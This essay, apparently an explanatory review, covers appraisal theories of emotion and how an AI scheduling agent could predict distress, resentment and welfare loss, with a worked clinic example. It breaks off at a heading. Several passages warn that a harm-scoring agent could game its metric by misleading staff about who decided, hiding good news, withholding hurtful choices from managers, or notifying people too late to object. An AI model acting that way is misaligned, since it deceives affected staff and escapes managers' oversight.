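# Using appraisal theories of emotion to let AI agents anticipate harm to humans

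## What appraisal theory says and how an agent could use it

Appraisal theories of emotion are psychological theories that explain a person's emotion by how the person evaluates, or appraises, an event. The appraisal covers whether the event matters to the person, whether it helps or blocks something they want, who is responsible for it, and what they can still do about it. Moors, Ellsworth and colleagues, in *Appraisal theories of emotion* (2013), tie appraisal to a person's "concerns", meaning everything the person cares about: needs, attachments, values, current goals and beliefs.

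An AI agent is a program that acts on someone's behalf with little supervision, such as by booking, buying or scheduling. If appraisal theory is roughly right, an agent could use it before acting to work out the action's effects, estimate how the people affected would evaluate them, and predict who would be upset and with whom.

For example, a clinic might use an agent to draw up its staff schedule. One shift is short of a nurse. Dana, who could cover it, has approved leave that day and plans to go to her sister's wedding. The agent can cancel her leave without asking her, ask her colleagues whether anyone will volunteer, or leave the shift unfilled. Cancelling her leave is the surest way to fill the shift but the worst option for Dana. Asking for volunteers takes time and may fail. Leaving the shift unfilled spares Dana but burdens the patients and the nurses on duty.

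Now suppose the clinic cancels the leave of two nurses, Dana and a colleague who had booked the day off only to use up her allowance. Both get the same message, but Dana misses the wedding, while her colleague loses a free day that she can take some other week. The two can agree on every fact and still feel differently. Smith and Lazarus, in *Emotion and Adaptation* (1990), attribute this to the difference between knowledge, which is what a person believes is happening, and appraisal, which is what that means for the person's own well-being. Beliefs, like goals, can make people react differently to the same event. In an example from *Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* (2026), a student who takes a poor exam result as proof of failure becomes sad, while a student who takes it as a chance to improve becomes determined. Appraisal theorists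 therefore expect the link between events and emotions to vary from person to person, and the link between appraisals and emotions to be much steadier. A predictor would rely on the link between appraisals and emotions.

### How the theory developed

Aristotle, Spinoza and Hume all wrote about emotion in something like these terms. The modern theory starts with the psychologist Magda Arnold, who in 1960 used the word "appraisal" for a direct, intuitive judgement of whether a thing is present or absent, good or bad for the person, and easy or hard to approach or avoid. *Appraisal Processes in Emotion* (Ellsworth and Scherer, 2003) traces the later history. In 1966 Richard Lazarus distinguished primary appraisal, a judgement of what a situation means for one's well-being, from secondary appraisal, a judgement of one's ability to cope with it. Lazarus also stressed that people reappraise, so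 the same event can feel different an hour later because the person now sees it differently.

In the 1980s several researchers, mostly working independently, listed the questions that an appraisal answers, known as appraisal dimensions. Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth proposed eight in 1985: pleasantness, expected effort, attention, certainty, responsibility, control, legitimacy and perceived obstacles. They then asked people to recall times they had felt each of 15 emotions and to rate how they had seen each situation. *From Appraisal to Emotion* (Ellsworth and Smith, 1988) recounts that the ratings fell along six dimensions. People did not separate responsibility from control as the theory did.

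Klaus Scherer proposed in 1984 that people answer the appraisal questions in sequence, starting with whether anything new has happened and ending with whether someone has broken a norm, and that the emotion changes with each answer. Other theorists doubt that the order is fixed. None of them thinks that people ask themselves the questions in words, and most agree that appraisal is often automatic. *Computationally Modeling Human Emotion* describes a rehearsal film that shows how fast appraisal can be. A dove flew in through the window, and within about 2.6 seconds one actor showed surprise, backed away and raised an umbrella as if to hit the bird, and then tried to help it.

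In *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* (1988), Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins sorted emotions by what the person is reacting to: the consequences of an event, the action of an agent, or an object. Programmers took up the scheme largely because it is almost a set of rules.

### Which appraisals go with which emotions

Theorists' lists of appraisals differ, but nearly all include relevance (whether the event affects anything the person cares about), goal congruence (whether it helps or blocks what the person wants), certainty, control, and some form of accountability (whom the person holds responsible). Several theorists add fairness. Moors and colleagues give the example of a woman kept awake by her neighbour's noise. The noise blocks a goal, she sees the neighbour as its cause, and she does not know whether she can do anything about it.

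Sadness, fear, anger and guilt all begin with a relevant event that blocks a goal, but they differ on the remaining dimensions. The table gives the pattern that Smith and Lazarus proposed for each emotion, with anxiety in place of fear, and applies it to Dana.

| Emotion | Its theme | What completes the pattern | In Dana's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Irrevocable loss | Nothing she can do, and no prospect of improvement | The wedding has gone ahead without her |
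| Fear (anxiety) | Uncertain threat | Doubt about whether she could bear the outcome | She hears that someone will lose their leave, but not who |
| Anger | Blaming another | Someone else is accountable | The clinic approved her leave and then took it back |
| Guilt | Blaming oneself | She herself is accountable | She promised her sister she would come before the leave was final |

A person can cause harm without being held accountable for it. Smith and Lazarus point out that people hold someone less accountable for a harm that seems unintentional, just or unavoidable, and that anger depends heavily on whether the other person could have done otherwise. People who must hurt others at work know this, and say they hate to do it but it is their job. They admit to causing the harm but try to shift the blame to their role.

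Ellsworth and Smith tested these patterns by asking 240 Stanford students to recall a particular kind of unpleasant experience, such as one that someone else had caused, and rate their emotions from 1 to 9. When another person had caused or controlled the experience, ratings averaged 5.80 for anger and 2.97 for guilt. When the students themselves had been responsible or in control, anger averaged 4.51 and guilt 5.00. Sadness was highest, at 6.91, when circumstances beyond anyone's control had determined what happened. This result is less certain because those events were also more unpleasant and more important, and the difference in sadness disappeared once the researchers controlled for such factors. Contrary to prediction, uncertainty did not distinguish fear from the other unpleasant emotions.

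Fairness is also hard to isolate as an appraisal. Students who recalled something unfair reported much the same emotions as students who recalled something another person had caused, except that they reported less fear, so in unpleasant situations the two appraisals may be nearly the same. Yet *Intensity and Duration of Negative Emotions* reports that people also saw a good deal of injustice in episodes of sadness (a mean rating of 4.27, against 4.97 for anger and 2.54 for fear). Ratings of another person's responsibility separated the emotions more sharply, averaging 5.82 for anger and 1.73 for guilt.

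The broadest evidence comes from *Associations between cognitive appraisals and emotions* (2024), a meta-analysis of 309 studies. Of the links that theorists had predicted between an appraisal and an emotion, 75.0% were statistically significant, with a mean correlation of .33. That correlation is respectable for psychology, but it means that a typical single appraisal accounts for only about a ninth of the variation in an emotion. A predictor that combines several appraisals can do better, but its predictions of Dana's feelings would still be uncertain.

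### The constructionist objection

Smith and Lazarus called the step from appraisal to emotion a psychobiological law, meaning that two people who make the same appraisals will feel the same emotion, whatever their circumstances. Constructionists such as Lisa Feldman Barrett and James Russell deny this. They think a person constructs an emotion in the moment from a general feeling of being well or unwell, calm or stirred up, together with the situation and the concepts that their language and culture supply. On this account, anger has no brain circuit of its own. The everyday word covers a loose collection of mental and bodily states, so two people who both blame the clinic may be in different states. The patterns in the table might then describe what English speakers mean by "anger" more than what causes anger.

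Many appraisal theorists have moved some way towards the constructionist view. Ellsworth and Scherer treat appraisals as parts of an emotion as well as causes of it, and allow for many shades of "almost-anger" between the named categories. If the constructionists are right, a predictor can't infer a single emotion word from a fixed pattern of appraisals. It can still usefully predict that Dana will feel bad, and that she will see the cancellation as blocking something important and as the clinic's doing, whatever emotion follows. The correlations in the meta-analysis also hold whichever theory explains them, so a predictor could still give odds on several emotion words, provided that someone checks those odds on people like the ones it will affect.

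### Forward appraisal, reverse appraisal and reading faces

Forward appraisal uses a person's situation, goals and beliefs to predict the emotion they will probably have. Reverse appraisal infers the person's goals and beliefs from their emotion. *Computational Models of Emotion*, by Marsella, Gratch and Petta, gives everyday examples of reverse appraisal. A frown at a remark suggests that the listener disagrees, and joy at an outcome suggests that the person wanted it. Similarly, if Dana looks stricken when a manager mentions the date, the manager can guess that something important falls on it.

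Emotion recognition is a different task, in which a program labels a person's emotion from their face, voice or pulse without needing to explain why they feel it. The label is open to doubt, since psychologists still disagree about how far such displays reflect what people feel and how far they are social signals.

Reverse appraisal and emotion recognition both require a reaction to interpret. By the time Dana looks upset at the news, the agent has already cancelled her leave. The agent can learn what she cares about from her earlier reactions and so improve its later forecasts, but it needs forward appraisal to anticipate harm before it acts.

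### From a proposed action to a decision

The clinic's agent first predicts what event a proposed action would cause. It then combines that event with Dana's goals and beliefs to infer how she would appraise it, predicts her emotion from those appraisals, and uses that prediction in its decision. The agent has to repeat these steps for each of its three options and for each person an option would affect.

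The agent can make mistakes before it considers how Dana will appraise the event. It may predict that cancelling her leave will fill the shift, and miss the chance that she refuses or has already left town. It also has to predict how she will perceive the event. *Formalizing Cognitive Appraisal* (Broekens and DeGroot, 2006) describes perception as filtering and translating what happens in the world, and people as appraising the result. An automatic notice on the eve of the wedding and a phone call well ahead of it change the schedule in the same way, but Dana experiences them as different events.

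Dana's goals and beliefs are harder to find out. A leave record may show only a date and an approval, which wouldn't distinguish her from the colleague who was using up her allowance. Even with a full list of Dana's goals, an agent would have to work out how much this event matters to them, and Ellsworth and Scherer concede that psychologists have little concrete understanding of how people do that. An event can also serve one goal and block another, as this one would if Dana wanted both the extra pay and to be at the wedding.

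How Dana appraises the loss depends largely on blame. She might hold the clinic accountable, or her manager, or whoever installed the software, or the colleague whose absence left the gap. If the agent never asked for volunteers, she can point to something the clinic could easily have done instead, which by Smith and Lazarus's reasoning makes anger more likely. If it had asked and found nobody, the same loss might bring more sadness and less anger. Marsella and colleagues note that appraisal theorists seldom spell out how a person decides who is to blame, so the programmer has to work out the steps.

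When the agent infers emotions from appraisals, its inferences are subject to all the uncertainty in the evidence above. Most of the students in Ellsworth and Smith's experiment reported two or more emotions at once, and Dana's emotions may change between the first message and the day of the wedding. Current language models can make a fair attempt at this step. In *CAREBench* (2026), the stronger models' predictions shifted with relevance and goal congruence much as human ratings did. When a prediction is wrong, though, the cause is hard to find. Broekens and DeGroot observe that a mismatch between a model's emotion and a person's could come from a bug in the program, a fault in the theory, or an unrecorded influence on the person.

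The agent can make a bad decision even when all its predictions are right. It might consider Dana's anger but overlook the patients who wait longer on an unfilled shift, or the junior nurse who "volunteers" because refusing feels risky. It might also treat the strongest predicted emotion as the greatest harm, even though people may be furious over very small losses. Distress, resentment and welfare loss don't always occur together, so a nurse who shrugs off a cancelled day may still be worse off for it.

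## Choosing what to predict: distress, resentment or welfare loss

Anyone building a predictor for the clinic's agent must first decide what it should predict, because people use the word "harm" for at least three things. Distress is the displeasure people feel when an event blocks their goals. Resentment is anger at someone they hold responsible for wronging them. Welfare loss is being worse off than they would otherwise have been, whether or not they feel it.

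If the agent cancels Dana's leave the day before the wedding, she will probably feel distress and resentment and also be worse off. In other cases only one or two of these occur, so the choice of which to predict matters.

Say Dana asks for a day off that three colleagues have already booked, and the clinic refuses under a rule she knows and accepts. She is upset, but nobody has wronged her and she doesn't think anybody has. An agent that took her distress as a sign of wrongdoing would reverse the refusal and take the day from a colleague with a better claim to it.

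A year later, the agent drops Dana from a promotion list because of an error in her file. She never learns she was on it, so she feels no distress and resents nobody, but she has lower pay and duller work than she would have had. Even someone who thinks only pleasure counts can call this a loss, because Dana would have had more pleasure in the better job.

Or perhaps the clinic has cancelled her leave so often that she no longer expects to keep it. When it cancels again, she loses a day with her family, just as she did the first time, but by now she feels little resentment.

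Resentment can also occur with hardly any loss. Suppose a manager cancels Dana's leave, then restores it an hour later because a colleague has volunteered to cover for her. Dana still gets to the wedding, but she may resent the manager for months.

### What turns distress into resentment

According to *Anger Elicitation in Tonga and Germany* (Bender, Spada and colleagues, 2012), most appraisal theorists agree that anger arises when another person causes a bad event and bears a high degree of responsibility for it. The amount of damage affects how strong the anger is. A person can cause something without being responsible for it, as when a girl slips and drops a glass. A resentful person also believes that someone has wronged them.

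P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) gives an account of what that wrong consists in. In Strawson's example, if someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if they had done it out of contempt, but the contempt brings a kind and degree of resentment that the accident does not. People demand some goodwill from those they deal with, and they resent ill will or indifference. Sometimes the attitude is nearly the whole injury, as with a deliberate insult, which is why Dana can resent a cancellation that lasted only an hour.

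Strawson distinguishes two kinds of plea that soften resentment. The first kind, such as "He didn't know" or "They left him no alternative", suggests that the injury showed no ill will, but on another occasion others could still properly resent the person who caused it. The second kind, such as "He's only a child", exempts the person from resentment, at least for now. Others then adopt what Strawson calls the objective attitude and see him as someone to manage, treat or train. They may fear or pity him, but they can't resent him and can only pretend to quarrel with him.

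The clinic could offer Dana either sort of plea. If it truthfully says that patients needed a nurse and nobody else could cover the shift, she has less to resent, however sad she is. If it blames the software, the plea works more like "He's only a child". Strawson was writing about attitudes to people, but a scheduling program is an obvious candidate for the objective attitude. Dana may not resent the program, but she may still resent the manager who put it in charge of her leave, if she takes that as a sign of how little the clinic cares.

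In the Ortony, Clore and Collins model, a rule-like scheme popular with programmers, "resentment" means displeasure at an event that is good for someone else. In this narrower sense, Dana feels resentment when a colleague she dislikes gets Christmas off, but not when the clinic cancels her own leave, unless she is thinking of someone who gains from it. The model's nearest equivalent to Strawson's resentment is "anger", which combines displeasure at an event with disapproval of the action that caused it. *A formal model of emotion triggers* (Steunebrink, Dastani and Meyer, 2011) puts part of the model into formal terms for software agents, and a programmer who uses such a formalisation also adopts its labels. An agent that used the model's "resentment" to look for people it had wronged would miss Dana's cancelled leave and flag her colleague's Christmas off. It could improve its score by giving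 staff less good news, or by hiding one nurse's good news from the others.

### The algorithmic outrage deficit

If resentment depends on perceived ill will, people should be less angry at a machine than at a person who does the same thing. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (2022), tested this in eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring. They call this weaker outrage the "algorithmic outrage deficit".

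In the basic design, participants read about a technology company that received many applications from women for engineering jobs and hired almost none of them. The cause was the first round of screening, where women systematically got lower ratings than men. Half the participants read that a human-resources specialist gave those ratings, and the other half read that a self-learning algorithm did. The researchers based the story on a screening tool that Amazon developed, which marked down applications containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Amazon scrapped the tool and says it never used it.

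The table gives the main comparison in each study. Scores run from 0 to 100 except where marked. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. Partial η² is roughly the share of variation not explained by other factors that the comparison accounts for.

| Study | Participants analysed | Measure | Algorithm | Human | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 230 | Perceived prejudiced motive | 54.0 | 72.4 | *d* = 0.69 |
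| 2 | 770 | Outrage at the discrimination | 61.1 | 73.4 | *d* = 0.42 |
| 3 | 458 | Rise in outrage at the company | 40.9 | 48.7 | partial η² = .014 |
| 4 | 211 | Negative view of the company | 54.4 | 59.7 | partial η² = .028 |
| 5 | 155 Norwegian technology workers | Outrage (1 to 7) | 6.16 | 6.60 | *d* = 0.34 |
| 6 | 783 | Outrage (1 to 7) | 5.52 | 5.85 | *d* = 0.28 |
| 7 | 737 | Outrage at a humanlike or a machinelike algorithm | 51.8 (humanlike), 52.1 (machinelike) | none | not significant |
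| 8 | 225 men | Company's legal liability | 49.1 | 66.6 | *d* = 0.61 |

The effect is moderate at best, and the researchers nearly missed it. In Study 2, the result from their first 240 participants was not statistically significant (*p* = .098), so they registered a plan for a larger sample and collected it. Five further replications, covering race, age and gender discrimination, all found the deficit, with effect sizes (*d*) between 0.26 and 0.80. The smallest effect came from the largest sample, 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population.

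Perceived motive seems to explain most of the difference in outrage. Participants in Study 2 thought the algorithm less prejudiced than the specialist, and once the researchers adjusted for that statistically, the difference disappeared. This adjustment can't establish cause, so in Study 6 they varied the apparent motive directly. Participants who read that the algorithm came from a firm known for hostility to women averaged 5.83 for outrage, about the same as for the human. Those who read that it came from a firm founded and run by women averaged 4.96. The researchers acknowledge that participants may simply have disliked the sexist firm and let that affect their other answers.

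Greater familiarity with AI may not remove the deficit. Among the Norwegian technology workers, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger one. The effect extends to praise, since participants gave a company less credit for hiring many women when an algorithm had favoured them than when a person had.

The evidence has two weaknesses when applied to Dana's case. First, Bigman and colleagues' participants judged discrimination against other people rather than against themselves. In the large British sample, the deficit was clear among men but only borderline among women, the group the discrimination affected. Second, the studies measured perceived prejudice, while Dana is more likely to complain of indifference. On Strawson's account, indifference should matter in the same way, but that is an inference.

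In Study 3, before participants learned of the discrimination, they were angrier at a company that used an algorithm (23.6) than at one that used a human screener (11.4). Learning of the discrimination raised their outrage less when an algorithm was responsible, and outrage at the two companies ended up at similar levels. The deficit may therefore apply more to anger at the act than to anger at the organisation behind it.

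Even a moderate deficit could distort an agent's choices. Suppose the clinic's agent can either cancel Dana's leave itself or recommend that her manager do it. She misses the wedding either way. If the agent measures harm by predicted resentment, and the deficit holds for Dana, it will score the cancellation as less harmful when it acts itself. Over many decisions, it would tend to make the hurtful ones itself, although those are the ones a manager most needs to see. It could also lower the harm score by telling Dana about the fair-minded people who programmed it, or by misleading her about who made the decision, but she would still miss the wedding.

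### Blame for machines that seem human

The deficit might shrink as AI systems come to seem more human. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo ran three studies on whether people blame an AI more when they see it as having a mind. In the first, 180 participants read about incidents based on real ones, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. They divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. Each extra point of perceived mind on a seven-point scale was associated with 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and about 3 fewer for the company.

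Joo then gave the AI a personality. In one version, a vaccine-allocation program was described as Tay, a tall 30-year-old who liked hiking and *Star Wars*. Participants blamed it more than the same program without the description, but they did not blame the people involved any less. When a third group again had to divide a fixed 100% of the responsibility, they assigned more to the humanlike AI and less to the company, but both results only just reached significance on one-tailed tests. In all three studies, participants blamed the AI less than the humans. Joo measured blame as a judgement and did not measure anger, and suspects that people who blame an AI may not feel angry at it.

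The limited evidence on anger supports that suspicion. In Study 7 of the discrimination research, participants thought a humanlike algorithm was more prejudiced than a machinelike one but were no more outraged by it. The researchers suggest that people also trust and forgive a humanlike machine more, which offsets the effect of seeing it as more prejudiced.

Yam, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *When your boss is a robot*, found something similar among people who were directly affected. A robot supervisor told 179 students, one at a time, that they had done very badly on two football tasks. Half met a robot with an animated face, a human voice and the name Paul, and the rest met one with a blank screen, a mechanical voice and the name Robot 17,541. Each student could then turn a knob to divert power from the robot, up to a setting that would put it into something like a coma. Students thought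 Paul was more capable of thinking and planning. Those who saw more of this capacity in the robot felt more abused, and those who felt more abused diverted more power. But the students with Paul did not, on the whole, feel more abused or retaliate more than the others (correlations of −.01 and .01). The humanlike design affected retaliation only through these perceptions, and too weakly to show up in the overall comparison.

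Blame also depends on how much the AI decides for itself. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) described an AI that hacks bank accounts to make money for its user. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen the means, participants rated the AI's blame at 73.7 out of 100 and the user's at 49.7. They blamed the user more if the user had told the AI to hack the accounts, with ratings of 86.7 for the user and 47.4 for the AI. When the AI gave the instruction and a human carried it out, participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause, even for the same act.

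If this carries over to the clinic, a manager who tells the agent to fill the shift will get less blame for Dana's lost leave than one who tells it to cancel the leave. The agent's name and voice may also shift some of the blame, though Dana loses the same day of leave in every case.

Carro and Lagnado also asked participants how likely the theft would have been without the AI, and how likely without the user. When the user had ordered the hacking, the two answers did not differ significantly, but participants blamed the user far more than the AI. Their blame therefore reflected much more than their judgement of whose involvement had made the theft more likely.

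### Welfare loss as a counterfactual

On the counterfactual account of harm, the agent harms Dana if its action leaves her worse off than she would have been without it. Her welfare loss is W₀ − W₁ when that is positive and zero otherwise, where W₀ is her welfare without the action and W₁ is her welfare after it. Her opinion of the agent matters only if that opinion lowers her welfare, and she can suffer a loss without ever finding out.

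The agent has to estimate W₀ and W₁, because only one of them will happen. It will miss possible losses if it averages gains and losses together before calculating the expected loss. Suppose moving one of Dana's shifts is equally likely to leave her 10 points better off or 10 points worse off on some scale of welfare. The average change is zero, but her expected loss is 5, because she has a one-in-two chance of losing 10. An agent that looks only at the average treats a chance of gain as cancelling a chance of loss, which is a moral judgment nobody asked it to make.

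A deeper difficulty is deciding what would have happened otherwise. Suppose that if the agent had not cancelled Dana's leave, her manager would have done so ten minutes later. She would have missed her sister's wedding anyway, so on the counterfactual account the agent did not harm her. The manager did nothing, so the account implies that nobody harmed her, even though she missed the wedding. Philosophers call this problem preemption. One could instead compare what happened with what would have happened if neither had acted, but that requires a rule for deciding whose actions to exclude.

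The account also tends to count failures to help as harms. If the agent gives the last free Saturday in June to someone else, Dana is worse off than if she had got it. Most people would say the agent had failed to benefit her, and would reserve "harm" for taking away a day she already had. The fair refusal raises the same problem, because Dana is worse off than if the clinic had said yes, but she has no complaint.

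Derek Parfit raised a harder problem about choices that affect which people will exist. Someone who exists only because of a bad policy can't be worse off than they would have been without it, provided their life is worth living. This problem hardly arises when an agent schedules staff, but it would for an agent advising on fertility treatment.

The practical answer for the clinic is to fix a baseline in advance, for instance that leave stands once a manager has approved it. The agent then measures losses from that baseline, regardless of what the manager might have done later. Someone still has to choose and defend the baseline, because it determines what staff have a claim to.

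### Adaptive preferences

Any estimate of W₀ and W₁ also needs a measure of how well off Dana is. The obvious measures are how satisfied she feels and how much of what she wants she gets. According to the argument from adaptive preferences, both can mislead, because people who have had little for a long time often learn to want little. Jon Elster illustrated this with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum used the argument to oppose judging deprived people's well-being by how contented they say they are.

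After years of cancelled leave, Dana may have stopped planning trips and may say truthfully that she doesn't mind working through the summer. An agent that learned from complaints would make matters worse, because each time she complained less, it would predict less harm from cancelling her leave and become more likely to choose her again, while the colleague who protests loudly would keep every day she booked. Switching from complaints to preferences would not help much, because Dana has also come to want less.

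The usual remedy is to measure something that adapts less easily, such as how much rest people get or how much time they can spend with their families. Critics object that this lets whoever chooses the measures overrule what people say they want. They have a point, since many preferences change in ways that nobody needs to regret. Dana may have taken up gardening and really lost interest in travel, or she may only have given up hope of going. If the clinic guaranteed her leave for a year and she started booking trips, that would suggest she had given up hope. If she still didn't book any, the agent would have more reason to believe that she had lost interest.

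### Feelings as evidence of harm

Feelings can mislead, but they are still much of an agent's best evidence of welfare loss. Dana's distress suggests that something she cares about is at stake, perhaps something missing from any record. Her resentment suggests, often correctly, that somebody has treated her with disregard. Distress is also bad in itself, so it is part of the loss. Distress is a fairly good sign that a person has lost something, but calm is a poor sign that they haven't, because they may not know about the loss or may have stopped expecting better.

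*How Would The Viewer Feel?* (Mazeika, Tang and colleagues, 2022) was an early large-scale attempt to link feelings to wellbeing. It treats emotions as strong indicators of what people value, and introduces two datasets for training models to predict them. For one of these, Video Cognitive Empathy (VCE), annotators watched 61,046 short clips without sound and chose which of 27 emotions each clip most strongly evoked. The best model's top guess was among the three strongest emotions for 68.9% of test clips, compared with 35.7% for always guessing amusement.

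For Video to Valence (V2V), which uses 26,670 of the same clips, annotators said which of two clips was more pleasant to watch. The researchers kept a pair only if at least eight of nine annotators agreed. They trained a model to give each clip *x* a score *f*(*x*), so that the probability that clip B is more pleasant than clip A is 1 / (1 + e^(*f*(A) − *f*(B))). This turns the comparisons into a continuous scale, which the researchers treat as a measure of wellbeing. Their best model chose correctly in 86.7% of pairs, but put lists of three or four clips in the right order only 44.6% of the time.

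The two datasets together show that a mixture of emotions predicts pleasantness much better than joy alone. When the researchers used only the annotators' joy ratings, they got 51% of pairs right, barely better than chance. With all 27 emotions, they got 89.6%. An agent that predicts only whether Dana will be happy would therefore miss much of the information about how pleasant or unpleasant the experience will be for her.

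Pleasantness is still very different from welfare. Mazeika and colleagues cite Henry Sidgwick and other philosophers who identify what is good for a person with pleasant experience. Even on that view, welfare depends on pleasure over a whole life, and a rating of a 14-second clip can't capture the years of better work that Dana missed when she lost her promotion. The ratings also record the viewer's feelings rather than those of the people shown. Someone might enjoy a clip of a nurse joking with her patients without knowing that her sister is getting married that afternoon. The researchers discouraged using the datasets in deployed systems because their annotators might not represent other cultures or particular individuals.

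The agent therefore needs different targets for different decisions, as the table sets out for the clinic.

| Decision | What to predict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to cancel Dana's leave | Welfare loss | She misses the wedding whoever she blames for it |
| Which of several nurses should give up a day | Welfare loss, counting earlier cancellations | The nurses who have lost most leave may protest least |
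| Whom to leave off a promotion list | Welfare loss | The nurse may never find out |
| How and when to tell Dana of a decision the clinic has already made | Distress | A considerate message can spare her some upset even if the loss stays the same |
| Whether to consult staff and give them reasons first | Resentment | Staff react to the regard or disregard that the clinic shows them |
| Whether to pass a decision to a manager | Welfare loss, with high distress or resentment as an extra warning | A serious loss needs a manager's attention even if nobody is likely to complain |

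## Computing appraisals from a person's goals and plans

To predict distress or resentment, the clinic's agent needs a procedure that infers an emotion from a situation. Researchers have written such procedures by hand for decades, mostly to give characters in games and training simulations believable feelings. An agent could use the same procedures to predict a real person's feelings if someone supplies that person's goals.

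### EMA: from a causal record to an emotion

In *A Domain-independent Framework for Modeling Emotion*, Gratch and Marsella present EMA, a program that implements Smith and Lazarus's theory. They used it to run virtual soldiers and civilians in a simulation where army trainees practise difficult decisions.

EMA keeps a record of a person's beliefs about the past, the present and the possible future. Each action in the record has effects, and preconditions that must hold before anyone can perform it. One action's effect can satisfy or undo another action's precondition. The record also includes the probability of each outcome, who did or intends each action, and utilities, which are numbers for how much each person wants an outcome.

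Dana's approved leave meets a precondition for going to the wedding, and cancelling the leave means that precondition is no longer met. The program can infer that the cancellation is bad from the wedding's high utility and the link between the leave and the wedding, without being told that cancelling leave is bad.

EMA then computes the appraisals from this record. The table lists the main appraisals in the later version of EMA, which Marsella and Gratch (2009) describe.

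| Appraisal | What EMA checks in the record | In Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Whether the outcome has utility for anyone, or affects something that does | The leave matters because the wedding does |
| Desirability | Whether the outcome helps or blocks what the person wants, and how much | Strongly negative |
| Likelihood | How probable the outcome is | High once the clinic sends the notice |
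| Expectedness | Whether any action the person knew of could have led to it | Low if the notice comes out of the blue |
| Causal attribution | Who acted, and whether they meant it, foresaw it or had no choice | The clinic, her manager or the agent |
| Controllability | Whether the person could do something to change the outcome | She may be able to swap shifts |
| Changeability | Whether anything else could change the outcome | A colleague may volunteer |

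Fixed patterns turn these values into emotions. An undesirable outcome produces fear while it is uncertain and sadness once it is certain, and a desirable one produces hope and then joy. An unexpected event produces surprise. People feel guilt when they cause something that is bad for someone else. Anger requires an undesirable outcome, someone else to blame, and some control over the outcome. In the earlier version, the strength of most emotions is utility multiplied by probability, so an 80% chance of losing something worth 50 produces fear with a strength of 40.

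Because EMA predicts anger only when a person has enough control over the situation, an agent that tries to avoid resentment would improve its score by giving Dana less chance to object. If it tells her so late that she can do nothing, her control is low, and EMA predicts fear or sadness instead of anger.

### Coping and reappraisal

EMA also models coping, meaning what people do about an emotion. Gratch and Marsella's example is a simulated oncologist, Dr Tom, whose eleven-year-old patient Jimmy is dying in great pain. Only morphine will relieve the pain, but Dr Tom believes that it may hasten death. On a scale from −100 to 100, a hastened death has a utility of −100 for Dr Tom and, he thinks, −20 for Jimmy. At first Dr Tom feels little fear, because he doubts that Jimmy's mother will agree to the drug. When she agrees, a hastened death becomes likely, and EMA generates anger at her for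 causing this. Dr Tom copes by denial. The program lowers his estimate of the chance that morphine will hasten death and repeats the appraisal, which now produces less fear and less anger.

When a person has control, EMA favours practical coping, such as making a plan or asking for help. When the person has little control but things may change by themselves, it favours waiting. Otherwise, the person changes their beliefs or wishes. Dana might first try to swap shifts, then wait in case someone volunteers, and finally tell herself that the wedding was never going to be much fun. Each step changes the record and therefore her emotion. An agent that forecast only her final emotion would count the last step as reducing harm, even though she still misses the wedding.

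EMA repeats its appraisals whenever the record changes, so Marsella and Gratch could use it to reproduce the actor's reactions in the film where a bird startles her. When she first sees the bird coming, it is too close for her to hit, so her control is low and the program produces fear. Once she has backed away far enough to swing her umbrella, her control rises and fear gives way to anger. The match is imperfect, because the program also produces anger when the bird gets hurt, whereas the actor looked concerned for it. The match is also weak evidence that EMA could have predicted her reactions, since Marsella and Gratch wrote a special rule to make the simulated actor suspect an attack and took some of the timings from the film. They report separate experiments that compare EMA with people's own accounts of their feelings.

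### Rules based on Ortony, Clore and Collins

Many character programs use the Ortony, Clore and Collins model instead. One of them, Clark Elliott's Affective Reasoner (1992), needed separate rules for each kind of situation. A typical rule stated that when a football team scores, the event is desirable to anyone who supports that team. Appraising an event that affects a nurse's leave would require a different rule.

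Popescu, Broekens and van Someren (2013), in *GAMYGDALA*, offer a more general engine that game designers can plug into any game. The designer lists each character's goals, with a utility between −1 and 1 for each. The designer also labels each event with its likelihood, who caused it, and its congruence with each goal it affects, again between −1 and 1. The engine then calculates:

- desirability = congruence × utility
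- intensity of emotion = desirability × change in the goal's likelihood, ignoring any minus sign

In one example, monsters surround a village. For a villager, the destruction of the village has a utility of −0.9, and the siege raises its likelihood from 0 to 0.8, so the villager's fear is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. When the monsters leave, the likelihood falls only to 0.5, because the engine's formula gives 0.5 whenever the latest event turns out to be false. The villager's relief is then only 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Players may never notice this, but if the clinic cancelled Dana's leave and then restored it, the same formula would give her only an even chance of reaching the wedding.

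The engine adds anger whenever another character causes an undesirable event, and calculates the anger's intensity in the same way. It doesn't account for whether that character had a choice. It would therefore predict equal anger at a manager who had asked everyone for help and at one who had asked nobody, which contradicts Smith and Lazarus's account of blame. It uses "resentment" in Ortony, Clore and Collins's narrow sense.

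Aylett and Louchart's *If I were you* describes a method closer to what the clinic's agent needs, though they designed it for drama. Their characters choose actions by "double appraisal". A character first selects several actions that suit its own emotions. It then imagines each action happening to itself, appraises it, and performs the one with the greatest emotional impact. An agent designed to avoid harming people could use a similar procedure but choose the action with the least negative impact.

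The weakness is that each character assumes everyone else would react as it would. Aylett and Louchart therefore tried a second version, which used the actual goals and emotions of every character in the scene. In a test with 46 people, stories from both versions generally scored higher for interest than stories without double appraisal, and neither version was clearly better than the other. The test used only one short scene, but it suggests that a dramatist gains more from considering other characters' feelings at all than from predicting them accurately. A scheduling agent needs that accuracy, because if it imagined its own day off being cancelled, it would treat Dana the same way as the colleague who was only using up her allowance.

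### Thespian: modelling other people's minds

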